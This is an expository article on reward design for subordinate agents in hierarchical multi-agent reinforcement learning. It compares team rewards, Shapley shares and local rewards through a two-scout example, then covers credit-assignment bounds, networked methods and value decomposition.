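# Local rewards for subordinate agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning hierarchies

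## Commanders, subordinates and rewards: the setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs in one environment, where each program's results depend partly on what the others do. Some of these systems are hierarchies, in which one learning program gives orders and others act on them. The designer of a hierarchy has to decide what reward each of the lower programs will learn from. They can all receive the same reward, based on the whole team's result, or each can receive a separate one. In the strictest version of separate rewards, called local rewards, each program's reward depends only on what that program itself observes and does. The choice has large effects because training steers a program towards whatever increases its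 reward, and a reward that looks sensible for one program can encourage behaviour that hurts the team.

### One learning agent

In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the *agent* is the program that learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. The environment is always in some *state* $s$, a full description of the situation. When the agent takes an *action* $a$, the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a single number that may be negative. The agent's rule for acting is its *policy* $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives.

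An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would never pay a cost now for a gain later. The usual target is therefore the expected *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps counts as 7.29 now.

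Agents seldom see the whole state. Each agent receives an *observation* $o$, such as a camera image or its own coordinates. One observation can leave a lot out, so remembering earlier ones often helps. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

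An agent often does not see its reward while it acts. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the policy may never receive it as an input, so the reward can depend on information the agent does not have. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) note in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that the agents in one of their experiments earn reward during an episode but do not observe it, so they cannot find a target by moving in whatever direction increases the reward.

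### Several agents in a Markov game

With several agents the same picture becomes a *Markov game*, and a *partially observable* Markov game if each agent sees only part of the state. There are $N$ agents. At each step agent $i$ receives its own observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$ with its own policy $\pi_i$. All the actions together determine how the state changes. Agent $i$ then receives its own reward

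$$r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

and learns to maximise its own discounted return. The formula allows a reward to depend on the entire state and on everybody's actions, though nothing forces it to. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on environments where rewards are rare, writes the rewards of one step as a list with one entry per agent, which is a handy way of seeing what the designer has to fill in.

If every entry in the list is the same number, the agents share a *team reward*, and researchers call the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. If the entries can differ, they are *individual rewards*. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) observes that individual rewards are more general, because a designer can write any team reward as $N$ identical individual rewards but cannot write every set of individual rewards as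 one team reward. The *team objective* $G$ is the quantity that the designer wants the whole group to maximise. The designer may give every agent $G$ as its reward, or may give the agents other rewards and hope that these lead to a high $G$.

Limited views make these games hard. For one agent that sees the full state, the computation needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a Dec-POMDP, Amato describes the worst-case growth as essentially doubly exponential. But without limited views there would hardly be a multi-agent problem. Panait and Luke argue in their 2005 survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, that agents who all knew everything would amount to parts of one central controller.

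### Commanders and orders

A *commander* is an agent that chooses orders for other agents. A *subordinate* receives orders and acts in the environment. An *order* is a message from the commander that sets the subordinate's current goal. This setup needs no new mathematics because giving an order is a kind of action, as Ahilan and Dayan note, and the subordinate receives the order as part of its observation $o_i$.

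The names for the levels vary from paper to paper. Ahilan and Dayan use "managers" and "workers", while *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), on wargame simulations, puts commanders above managers and managers above operators. Every 40 phases, its commander picks one of nine grid locations and assigns the surrounding area to the managers as their zone of operations. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the commander orders an aircraft to follow one of three low-level policies and does not steer it directly. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar commander whose attack order also specifies which of two opponents to target.

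In all of these the commander works on a coarser scale than its subordinates, but it does not necessarily see everything. In both air-combat systems the commander's policy runs for one aircraft at a time, and its observations cover little more than that aircraft's nearest neighbours. An agent is suited to command when it knows something the others need. Ahilan and Dayan suggest giving the role to agents with key information about the overall task, and using agents that have a narrow view but can act as subordinates. In one of their test tasks, the commander is a "speaker" that can see which landmark is the target but cannot move, and its subordinate is a "listener" that can move but does not know the target.

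### Two scouts and two sites

Most of the difficulties appear in a very small example. Two scouts each travel to one of two sites. The travel penalty is 1 for site A and 2 for site B. The team scores 10 if the scouts cover both sites and 4 if they cover only one, and the team objective $G$ is this score minus both scouts' travel penalties. Each scout makes one choice and then the episode ends, so discounting has no effect. A commander sends each scout an order that names a site. Each scout sees only its own position and order.

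| Team objective $G$ | Scout 2 goes to A | Scout 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Scout 1 goes to A** | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| **Scout 1 goes to B** | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 |

The best result is 7, and there are two ways to get it. The scouts have to settle on the same one, which is where orders help. Suppose there were no orders and both scouts ran the same policy, as happens when a designer trains identical agents with one shared set of parameters. If each scout independently goes to A with probability $p$, the expected value of $G$ is

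$$2p^2 + 7 \cdot 2p(1-p) + 0 \cdot (1-p)^2 = 14p - 12p^2,$$

which peaks at $p = 7/12$ with a value of about 4.1. A commander that sends one scout to A and the other to B gets 7, provided that both go where it sends them. (Fixed roles would do it too, with scout 1 always at A and scout 2 always at B, as long as nothing about the mission ever changes.)

### Two meanings of "local reward"

The phrase "local reward" has at least two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

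The term "local reward" has two meanings. The first is an agent's own share of the team's result. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a "shared reward approach", which gives every agent the team's whole reward, with a "local reward approach", which divides that reward among the agents according to what each contributed. The second is a reward computed only from information local to the agent. Ahilan and Dayan describe workers that each compute their own reward with a function $r_i: \mathcal{O}_i \times \mathcal{A}_i \to \mathbb{R}$, whose only inputs are the worker's own observation and action.

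An agent's reward can be a share of the team's result and still require information from the whole system. Wang and colleagues base their division on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Under this rule, an agent's share is the average amount it adds to the total when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could have joined. Suppose scout 1 goes to A, scout 2 goes to B, and a team with nobody in it scores 0. If scout 1 joins first, it adds 4 − 1 = 3. Scout 2 alone would produce 4 − 2 = 2, so if scout 1 joins second, it raises the total from 2 to 7 and adds 5. Scout 1's share is the average of 3 and 5, which is 4. Scout 2's share is 3, and the two shares add up to $G$.

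If scout 2 is sent to A instead, scout 1's share drops from 4 to 1, even though scout 1 does and sees exactly the same things as before. The share therefore can't be computed from scout 1's position and order alone, so the method of Wang and colleagues uses the global state and the other agents' actions.

The reverse case is also easy to build. Suppose each scout's reward is minus its own travel cost, so it gets −1 at A and −2 at B. A scout can compute this reward from its position alone, but the reward is not a share of anything the team achieved. If the scouts split up instead of both going to A, the sum of their rewards falls from −2 to −3, while $G$ rises from 2 to 7.

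Sometimes one reward fits both meanings, which may be how the confusion started. If a team of robots is scored on the number of rocks it gathers, each robot can count its own rocks, and the counts add up to the team's score. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses this structure in its basic set-up, where each agent's reward depends on its own state and action, and the global reward is the sum over agents.

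*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) uses separate graphs for observation and reward, as did *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value Functions* (2022). The observation graph records which agents each agent can see, and the reward graph records whose states and actions each agent's reward depends on. The two graphs can differ, so what Syed and Bai call a local reward may depend on agents that its recipient cannot see.

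In their example of heating control in a building, each zone has a controller that measures only that zone's temperature and tries to maintain it, so neither graph has any link between zones. But heat passes through the walls, so a neighboring zone's controller affects this zone's future rewards even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula. A reward computed only from local information can therefore still depend on other agents' actions.

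For hierarchies, the word "local" is more useful if reserved for its informational meaning. A *local reward* is then an individual reward that depends only on what the agent itself observes and does. A scout's Shapley share is an individual reward but not a local one. A bonus for going to the site named in the scout's order is local, because the scout observes the order.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

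The scouts act on little information, but their training can use more, because it often takes place in a simulator, where the designer can see everything. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the algorithm may use information from all agents during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant paradigm for cooperative multi-agent learning.

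A common version trains a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ for each agent alongside a *critic* $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which estimates the expected return given the whole state and every agent's actions. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to decide which of the agent's actions to make more likely. After training, the designer discards the critics and keeps the policies. With $G$ as the reward, scout 1's critic can give a trip to A a lower estimate when scout 2 goes there too. The trained policy's only inputs are still scout 1's own position and order.

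Amato knows of no formal definition of the method, and he counts any training that uses information the agents will lack when they act. He traces the idea through planning research to work on team decisions in the 1950s, where it was natural to work out one solution for the team and then give each member its part.

A designer can also keep control central during execution, but the number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents need fast and reliable communication. Alternatively, each agent can learn entirely by itself from its own observations, actions and rewards. Syed and Bai point out that this independent learning does not converge in general, because every agent faces an environment that keeps changing as the others learn. They also point out that a central trainer is sometimes impossible to set up or requires too much communication.

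Central training widens the choice of rewards. A policy does not need the reward as an input, so a designer with a simulator can train scout 1 on the full $G$ or a Shapley share of it, even though scout 1 could compute neither. A local reward is then optional and needs another justification, such as faster learning. Outside the simulator, a local reward may be the only one available. Panait and Luke give the example of foraging robots, for which it may not be easy to collect in one place the information about everything the team has found.

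Central training does not change what a reward measures. If scout 1 has the travel-cost reward and a critic that sees the entire state, the critic will learn to predict travel costs very accurately. Its predictions will not account for whether the team covered both sites, and scout 1 will learn to go to A.

The designer of this small team could train each scout on $G$, some share of $G$, a reward for the scout's own trip, a bonus for going where the commander says, or a measurable stand-in for what the commander wants. Which reward should the designer choose, and what will the two scouts then do?

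## What a reward computed from local observations can express

Of these options, a reward for the scout's own trip is the easiest to supply. But if two situations look the same to an agent and it takes the same action in both, any local reward $r_i(o_i, a_i)$ must be the same in both, however much the situations differ for the team.

The scout example shows this limit. Suppose scout 1 is at A. If scout 2 is at B, scout 1 adds 5 to $G$, as in the Shapley calculation. If scout 2 is also at A, $G$ is 2 but would be 3 without scout 1, so scout 1 lowers it by 1. Without orders to tell the cases apart, scout 1 observes the same thing in both, so a reward computed from its observations must have the same value whether its contribution is +5 or −1.

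The obvious candidate is the average. If scout 2 goes to A with probability $p$, then scout 1's presence at A is worth

$$5(1-p) - 1 \cdot p = 5 - 6p.$$

The same calculation for B gives +4 when scout 2 is at A and −2 when it is at B, which averages to $6p - 2$.

| Probability that scout 2 goes to A | Value of scout 1 at A | Value of scout 1 at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7/12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
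| 1 | −1 | 4 |

So the right local reward depends on the other scout's policy, which changes during training. Suppose the designer assumes an untrained partner with $p = 1/2$ and gives each scout a reward of 2 for reaching A and 1 for reaching B. Both scouts learn to go to A. Now $p = 1$, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 4. If the designer corrects the rewards, both scouts move to B, and the rewards are wrong again in the other direction. Kok and Vlassis (2006) warn in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* that agents that learn independently may oscillate for this kind of reason.

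The designer can solve this problem while keeping the rewards local. The designer can reward scout 1 only for A and scout 2 only for B. The team then gets 7, but the designer has to work out the division of labour beforehand and write it into the rewards. The designer can also give the scouts better sensors. If scout 2 leaves later and can see where scout 1 went, that information is part of $o_2$, so a local reward can encourage scout 2 to choose the empty site. How much a local reward can express therefore depends on how much the agent can observe.

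### What the reward uses and what the policy sees

Training both scouts on $G$ removes the limit on the reward, but each policy still has only its own observation to act on. Two scouts that start from the same place, share one randomised policy and receive no orders therefore still average at most $49/12$, or about 4.08, against 7 when they split up. No choice of reward can raise this ceiling, because the formula behind it, $14p - 12p^2$, already covers every policy these scouts could have. (At the peak, $p = 7/12$, the two sites are worth the same to each scout, as the table shows, so neither scout can improve the result by changing its own behaviour.)

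Separate policies remove the ceiling, as orders do. If scout 1 goes to A with probability $p_1$ and scout 2 with probability $p_2$, the average is

$$7p_1 + 7p_2 - 12p_1p_2.$$

The slope in $p_1$ is $7 - 12p_2$. Once scout 2 goes to A more than 7/12 of the time, scout 1 does better by going there less, which makes A more attractive for scout 2. Random variation in training is enough to start this process, which ends with one scout always at A, the other always at B, and a result of 7. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* presents an algorithm for learning in this setting, where agents with their own observations and policies all receive the same payoff. The algorithm finds local optima, meaning joint policies that no small change improves. In other games, a local optimum can be much worse than the best result, but this game has only two and both are worth 7.

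### Other agents as noise

When a reward depends on information the agent lacks, the missing part acts as noise. Suppose scout 1 learns from $G$ while scout 2 goes to each site half the time. A trip to A then earns 7 or 2, for an average of 4.5, and a trip to B earns 0 or 7, for an average of 3.5. Site A is better by 1 on average, but scout 1 has to learn this from rewards that vary by 5 at A and 7 at B, depending on a choice by scout 2 that it can't observe. A central critic that observes both scouts can account for this variation.

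Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, try to remove this noise from the agent's side. They assume that the team reward $g_t$ at time $t$ is the sum of two parts:

$$g_t = r(i) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + z_t.$$

Here $r(i)$ is the agent's own fixed contribution in state $i$, and $b_t$ is everyone else's contribution, which drifts by a small random amount $z_t$ at each step. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities through noisy measurements, estimates both. When a reward differs from the prediction, the filter splits the error across its estimates of $r(i)$ and $b_t$ according to how uncertain each one is. After many visits to a state, its estimate of $r(i)$ is firm, so it attributes most of any new error to $b_t$. The agent then does ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, with the filtered estimate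 of $r(i)$ in place of the team reward.

The first test used one agent on a 5-by-5 grid, where the true rewards lay between 0 and 20 but the added noise pushed the signal as high as 250. The filtering agent still learned a good policy. Its reward estimates were all about 4 too low, but a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking of actions.

In the more telling test, ten agents on such a grid each received the sum of all ten rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy, and three settled on slightly worse ones. About half of the ordinary Q-learners found the best policy early on. When the others began to collect rewards too, the early learners' reward signal changed and their performance collapsed. Chang and colleagues say these agents "unlearned" their good behaviour.

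That test is the filter's clearest success, but a local reward would have worked there from the start. The agents did not interfere with each other and their rewards added up, so each agent had a fixed contribution to recover. The scouts' contributions are not fixed. Scout 1 earns the team 7 more at A than at B when scout 2 is at B, but 5 less when scout 2 is at A. No fixed pair of values $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ fits both cases, so the filter has no fixed contribution to recover. The filter may still help somewhat outside its assumptions. Chang and colleagues also tested it on eight mobile relay nodes on a 4-by-4 grid, with overall network performance as the reward, and the filtering nodes did better on average over ten runs.

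### When an agent's own reward is enough

An agent can safely maximise its own local reward if two conditions hold together. The team objective has to be a sum of local rewards, and no agent's actions may affect another agent's future. Each part of the sum then depends on one agent only, and making every part as large as possible makes the sum as large as possible. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, write the result as

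$$\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a} Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s rewards. When some agents do affect each other, Zohar and colleagues put them in groups and maximise group by group. Smaller groups make learning easier but fit fewer problems.

$G$ is not a sum of local rewards for the scouts. If it were, say $G = f_1(a_1) + f_2(a_2)$, then the two outcomes where the scouts go to the same site would have the same total as the two outcomes where they split up, since each total would contain $f_1(A)$, $f_1(B)$, $f_2(A)$ and $f_2(B)$ once. But the total is 2 + 0 = 2 when they go to the same site and 7 + 7 = 14 when they split up. The travel penalties do add up across scouts, so local rewards can express that part of $G$ exactly, but they cannot express the score for covering the sites.

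Even when the team objective is additive, an agent's local reward may not reflect how good its policy is. In *Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning Through Agreement*, Varshavskaya, Kaelbling and Rus simulated a robot made of 15 connected blocks that has to crawl sideways by rearranging itself. Each block senses only which of the eight cells around it contain other blocks, and its reward is how far it has moved by the end of the episode. The team objective is the average of these distances, so it is additive. But a block can move only if its neighbours are in suitable places, so a block with an excellent policy may get no reward because the others prevent it from moving.

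With purely local rewards, the blocks learned almost nothing. After 100,000 episodes, their policies left the robot stuck in all ten test runs. When every block received the true average of all the blocks' rewards, the robot got stuck in a mean of 0.4 runs out of ten. Varshavskaya and colleagues then had the blocks estimate that average themselves by repeatedly averaging their rewards with those of adjacent blocks. The robot got stuck in 0.2 runs out of ten, which is not meaningfully different from 0.4. The blocks' estimate can be quite wrong because blocks with many neighbours count for more. In one arrangement it was 0.63 when the true average was 2.4. Even so, the blocks learned far more from a rough estimate of the team's result than from an exact measurement of their own movement.

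### Influence that fades with distance

In many teams, the agents depend on each other, but less tightly than the scouts do. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of its direct neighbours. Each agent has a local reward, and the team objective is the average of these rewards. In one example, the agents are stretches of road that control traffic signals, and each agent's reward is minus the number of vehicles queuing on its stretch. Because effects spread from neighbour to neighbour, a jam ten streets away takes time to affect an agent's queue.

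This delay puts a bound on how much distant agents matter. Influence travels one link per time step, so agents more than $\kappa$ links away cannot change agent $i$'s rewards before step $\kappa + 1$. If every reward lies between 0 and $\bar r$, all the rewards from that step onwards are worth at most

$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

after discounting. Changing the states and actions of every agent beyond $\kappa$ links therefore changes $Q_i$ by no more than this amount. Qu and colleagues call a bound of the form $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, with $\rho$ below 1, *exponential decay*.

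The bound from discounting alone is rather loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar r = 1$, $Q_i$ can be at most 10, and $\kappa$ has to reach 43 before the bound falls below 0.1, but few networks are that wide. The bound decays faster if the effects of disturbances fade quickly. Qu and colleagues show that if each agent's behaviour approaches its long-run pattern at a rate $\mu^t$ from any starting point, then $\rho$ falls from $\gamma$ to $\gamma\mu$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and a constant of 1 in that condition, $\kappa = 4$ is enough for the same accuracy.

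Decay limits how much distant agents affect agent $i$, but it does not make agent $i$'s own reward sufficient, because agent $i$ still affects its neighbours' rewards, which are also part of the team objective. In the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, each agent therefore adjusts its policy using the estimated values of all agents within $\kappa$ links, and needs to communicate with them during training but not afterwards. At $\kappa = 0$, the algorithm reduces to independent learning and its convergence guarantee is weakest. Even with a large $\kappa$, it guarantees only convergence to a point where small policy changes bring almost no improvement.

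Le and Ta select which rewards to count by time instead of distance. When they compute how an agent should change its policy, they count another agent's rewards only from the first moment that the first agent's action could have affected them. This loses nothing, because the action had no effect on the earlier rewards. In a sparse network each agent learns mostly from its own rewards, and in a fully connected one the method becomes ordinary learning from the team reward.

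Later work shows that the free bound depends heavily on discounting. If the team maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, a late effect counts as much as an early one, so delay alone no longer guarantees the bound. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) identifies a class of problems where influence still decays exponentially, and reports such decay in numerical tests on many randomly generated networks. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) relies on the same result, which holds under a condition on how strongly one agent can shift the probabilities of another agent's next state.

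How far the agents can see matters as well. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) considers policies that react to agents up to $\kappa_\pi$ links away. Influence can then jump $\kappa_\pi + 1$ links in a single step, and the guaranteed rate of decay becomes

$$\rho_0 = \gamma^{1/(\kappa_\pi+1)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, letting each agent react to its direct neighbours raises the per-link decay factor from 0.9 to about 0.95, so influence fades about half as fast. Better sensors therefore let a local reward express more, but they also make agents affect each other over longer distances. The number of agents at a given distance can grow by a factor of $\Delta - 1$ per link, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. When $(\Delta - 1)\rho_0$ is 1 or more, the bound that holds without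 extra assumptions is too weak for the paper's results, which then have to assume faster decay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is already the case in a network where some agents have three neighbours.

*Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) studies networks in which an agent's state changes only through its own actions and agents are linked through their policies. No approximation is needed in these networks, because the best direction for improving an agent's policy depends only on the rewards of agents within a fixed number of links. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) instead builds on the approximate version and also ignores agents beyond a chosen distance.

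None of this helps the two scouts, who are direct neighbours and finish in one step. It may not help larger hierarchies much either. If a commander chooses its orders using reports from all its subordinates, one subordinate's report can change another's next order. Any two subordinates are then only two links apart, through the commander, however far apart they are on the map.

### Passing value estimates to neighbours

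Agents can also take account of their effect on others by exchanging estimates. In *Distributed Value Functions* by Schneider, Wong and colleagues (1999), each node of a network senses, acts and receives reward locally, but tells its neighbours how valuable it currently estimates its own situation to be. Kok and Vlassis give the learning rule as

$$Q_i(s_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s_i,a_i) + \alpha\Big[R_i + \gamma \sum_{j} f(i,j)\, \max_{a'_j} Q_j(s',a'_j)\Big].$$

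The sum runs over agent $i$ and its neighbours, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward. The agent adds a mixture of its own and its neighbours' estimates of the next state's value, weighted by $f(i,j)$, whereas in ordinary Q-learning it would add only its own estimate. Commonly, each agent splits its estimate equally between itself and its neighbours.

Suppose three agents are in a line and agent 3 can earn a reward of 10. Agent 3 has one neighbour, so half of its estimate goes to agent 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this adds 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5 to agent 2's estimate of the situation one step earlier. Agent 2 splits its estimate three ways, so agent 1's estimate of the situation two steps earlier rises by 0.9 × ⅓ × 4.5 = 1.35. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to help agent 3, even though the two never communicate directly. Each agent learns to maximise a weighted sum of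 everyone's future rewards, in which distant agents count for less.

*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for neural networks and proves more about it. The paper explains that the weights should shrink with distance because the number of agents within one agent's reach can grow exponentially over time. If an agent counted every reward it might influence at full weight, the total would become very noisy and could even be infinite on large networks. In the paper's version, rewards spread over the network like heat, and the average of all the agents' values exactly equals the team's value.

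A change that raises some agents' values and lowers nobody's must therefore be good for the team, but one that helps one agent and hurts another may not be. Rashwan and colleagues state that their method may not find the best joint policy. On a firefighting task and three network tasks, the method beat training with purely local or purely global value estimates by up to 11%. It needs a known, fixed network, and they expect it to do worse where distant agents have to coordinate.

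Exchanging values also fails to solve the scouts' original problem. In Schneider and colleagues' rule, agent $i$'s estimate $Q_i(s_i, a_i)$ still takes only its own state and action as inputs. Scout 1 can learn from a neighbour's messages what a trip to A is worth to the team on average, but that average is again $5 - 6p$, and it changes whenever scout 2 changes its policy.

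## One team reward or a reward for each agent: speed of learning and what is learned

Training both scouts on $G$ avoids the limits of local rewards, but learning takes longer because each scout's reward also depends on the other's luck and exploratory actions. The *credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result.

### How the noise grows with the team

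Suppose $n$ agents each choose between two actions. The right action adds 1 to the team's total and the wrong one adds 0. While everyone still chooses at random, one agent's choice shifts the total by 1, but the others' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. With 100 agents this is about 5, five times the effect the agent has to detect. An agent that compares its average reward for the two actions has to try each one about 200 times before the uncertainty falls to half the size of the effect. With 100,000 agents it needs about 200,000 tries of each. If each agent saw its own contribution, one try would be enough.

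In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) use the term "spurious reward" for the part of a team reward that misleads an agent because it comes from teammates' behaviour the agent cannot see. They cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier in which two independent Q-learners failed on a game with one state and three actions each. Neither learner could distinguish its partner's exploration from randomness in the environment.

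### A limit for every algorithm

An algorithm that coordinates the agents' experiments could learn more efficiently than one that just compares averages. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that holds for any algorithm. They use the same one-step problem, in which each agent has two actions and receives a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. In each trial, the algorithm picks an action for every agent and then sees only the average of the $n$ rewards. The rewards are deterministic.

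The proof works by counting the answers that the algorithm could give. The average reward can take only $n+1$ values: $0, 1/n, 2/n, \ldots, 1$. After $m$ trials, the algorithm has received one of at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of rewards. If the algorithm is deterministic, that sequence determines its final answer, so it has at most $(n+1)^m$ possible answers.

Now let a coin flip decide which action is right for each agent. Any particular answer will be right for about half of the agents, and it is very unlikely to be right for nearly all of them. Bagnell and Ng bound this chance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random values is likely to stray from its mean. For an answer that scores at least 0.9, the chance is at most $e^{-0.32n}$. The chance that even one of the possible answers is this good is then at most

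$$(n+1)^m \, e^{-0.32n}.$$

If this is less than 1/4, there must be some arrangement of right actions on which the algorithm does badly. An algorithm that always comes within $\epsilon$ of the best score, for a fixed $\epsilon$ below 0.05, therefore needs

$$m \ge \frac{0.32n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to randomised algorithms by averaging over the algorithm's random choices.

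For $n = 100$ the formula gives $30.6/4.6 \approx 6.6$, so at least 7 trials are needed. The crude learner needs far more, 200 tries per action, so agents that learn independently from a team reward can need many more trials than the bound. For two scouts the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't rule out any number of trials.

For $n = 100{,}000$, the bound is about 2,780 trials. Bagnell and Ng illustrate their result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, and write that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. That is about 274 years, while the bound they prove is less than eight years. The larger figure leaves out the constant 0.32 and the logarithm. But it matches the simplest method that works, which is to switch one agent's action at a time and check whether the average rises. This method takes about one trial per agent, so the true minimum for this problem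 lies between the two figures.

### What separate rewards save

An algorithm that receives every agent's reward solves the same problem in one trial, whatever the number of agents. Noisy rewards take more trials, but the number still grows slowly with the number of agents. Suppose the algorithm must estimate the average reward of each of $n$ agents, with rewards between 0 and 1, so that all the estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with a probability of 95%. By Hoeffding's inequality, $\ln(40n)/0.02$ trials are enough, which is about 415 for 100 agents and 760 for 100,000. A thousand times as many agents need fewer than twice as many trials because every extra trial cuts each agent's chance of a bad estimate by a constant factor.

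Bagnell and Ng prove that this $O(\log n)$ growth also holds for problems with many states and steps, under some fairly strong assumptions:

- The team reward is the average of the agents' local rewards.
- Each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the states of at most $B$ agents, including itself, and the algorithm knows which agents these are.
- An exploration policy tries every action in every combination of these agents' states reasonably often.

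The algorithm runs the exploration policy, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the local data, then searches offline for the policy with the best team result in the estimated model. The theorem does not account for the computation needed for this search, which may be enormous. The bound also gets exponentially worse as $B$ grows. A commander that responds to reports from all its subordinates has all of them as neighbours, so the theorem is of little use for a large hierarchy of that kind.

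The theorem is a good argument for recording each agent's reward separately when the environment makes that possible, but it does not justify training each agent on its own reward alone. The algorithm uses the local rewards as data and chooses the policy that maximises their average, rather than having each agent maximise its own reward.

Bagnell and Ng also ran two experiments. In one, 400 independent agents each received a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 for the right action and 0.2 for the wrong one. An algorithm given each agent's reward learned faster than one that had to estimate those rewards from the team reward by least squares. A gradient-based learner that used the team reward without building a model did much worse than both.

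The other experiment is closer to ordinary practice because each agent learned from local rewards alone. The agents chose when to reboot computers in a ring, where a computer was more likely to fail if a neighbouring one had failed. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, agents that learned from the rewards in their own neighbourhood needed about as many examples in a ring of over 100 computers as in a small one. With the team reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng caution that learning from local rewards is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative solution.

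### Lazy agents

More trials average out noise, but an agent trained on a team reward can also learn to do nothing, and more trials may not undo that. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns a useful policy first. When the other explores, it gets in the way and lowers the team reward, so it learns to stay passive. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average whenever the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never improves.

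The same thing can happen to the scouts if they are allowed to stay at their base. Suppose scout 1 already goes to A every time. If scout 2 stays at the base, $G$ is $4 - 1 = 3$. Scout 2 has only begun to learn the way to B, and when it sets out, it ends up at A nine times out of ten. The average $G$ from setting out is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 7 = 2.5,$$

so scout 2 learns to stay at the base. It then stops practising the route, although a scout 2 that knew the way would raise $G$ to 7.

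Sunehag and colleagues saw lazy agents when they trained two agents as one central controller. Their remedy is *value decomposition*, which approximates the team's value function by a sum of individual ones:

$$Q\big((h^1,\dots,h^n),(a^1,\dots,a^n)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i).$$

Here $h^i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done. The training algorithm compares the sum of the $\tilde Q_i$ with the team reward and adjusts them all together, so the environment doesn't have to supply individual rewards. After training, each agent acts on its own $\tilde Q_i$. In two-player maze tasks where each agent saw only a small area around itself, this method did better than both central control and independent learning from the team reward. Sharing network weights between the agents also helps, because identical networks make it harder for one agent to become skilled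 while the other stays idle.

The sum is only an approximation, and a poor one for the scouts. If both scouts choose a site at random, the best-fitting sum predicts 5 when both go to A, 4 when they split up and 3 when both go to B. Each scout then picks A, but $G$ is only 2. Further training can correct this because the new data will include the low reward for A,A, but the scouts still have to sort out which of them should move to B.

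### What individual rewards cost

An individual reward can stop an agent from being lazy. Suppose each scout receives a reward of 4 for reaching either site, minus its own travel penalty, and nothing for staying at the base. Even a scout that often gets lost now does better by setting out. But the reward is $4 - 1 = 3$ at A and $4 - 2 = 2$ at B, wherever the other scout goes, so both scouts learn to go to A and $G$ is 2.

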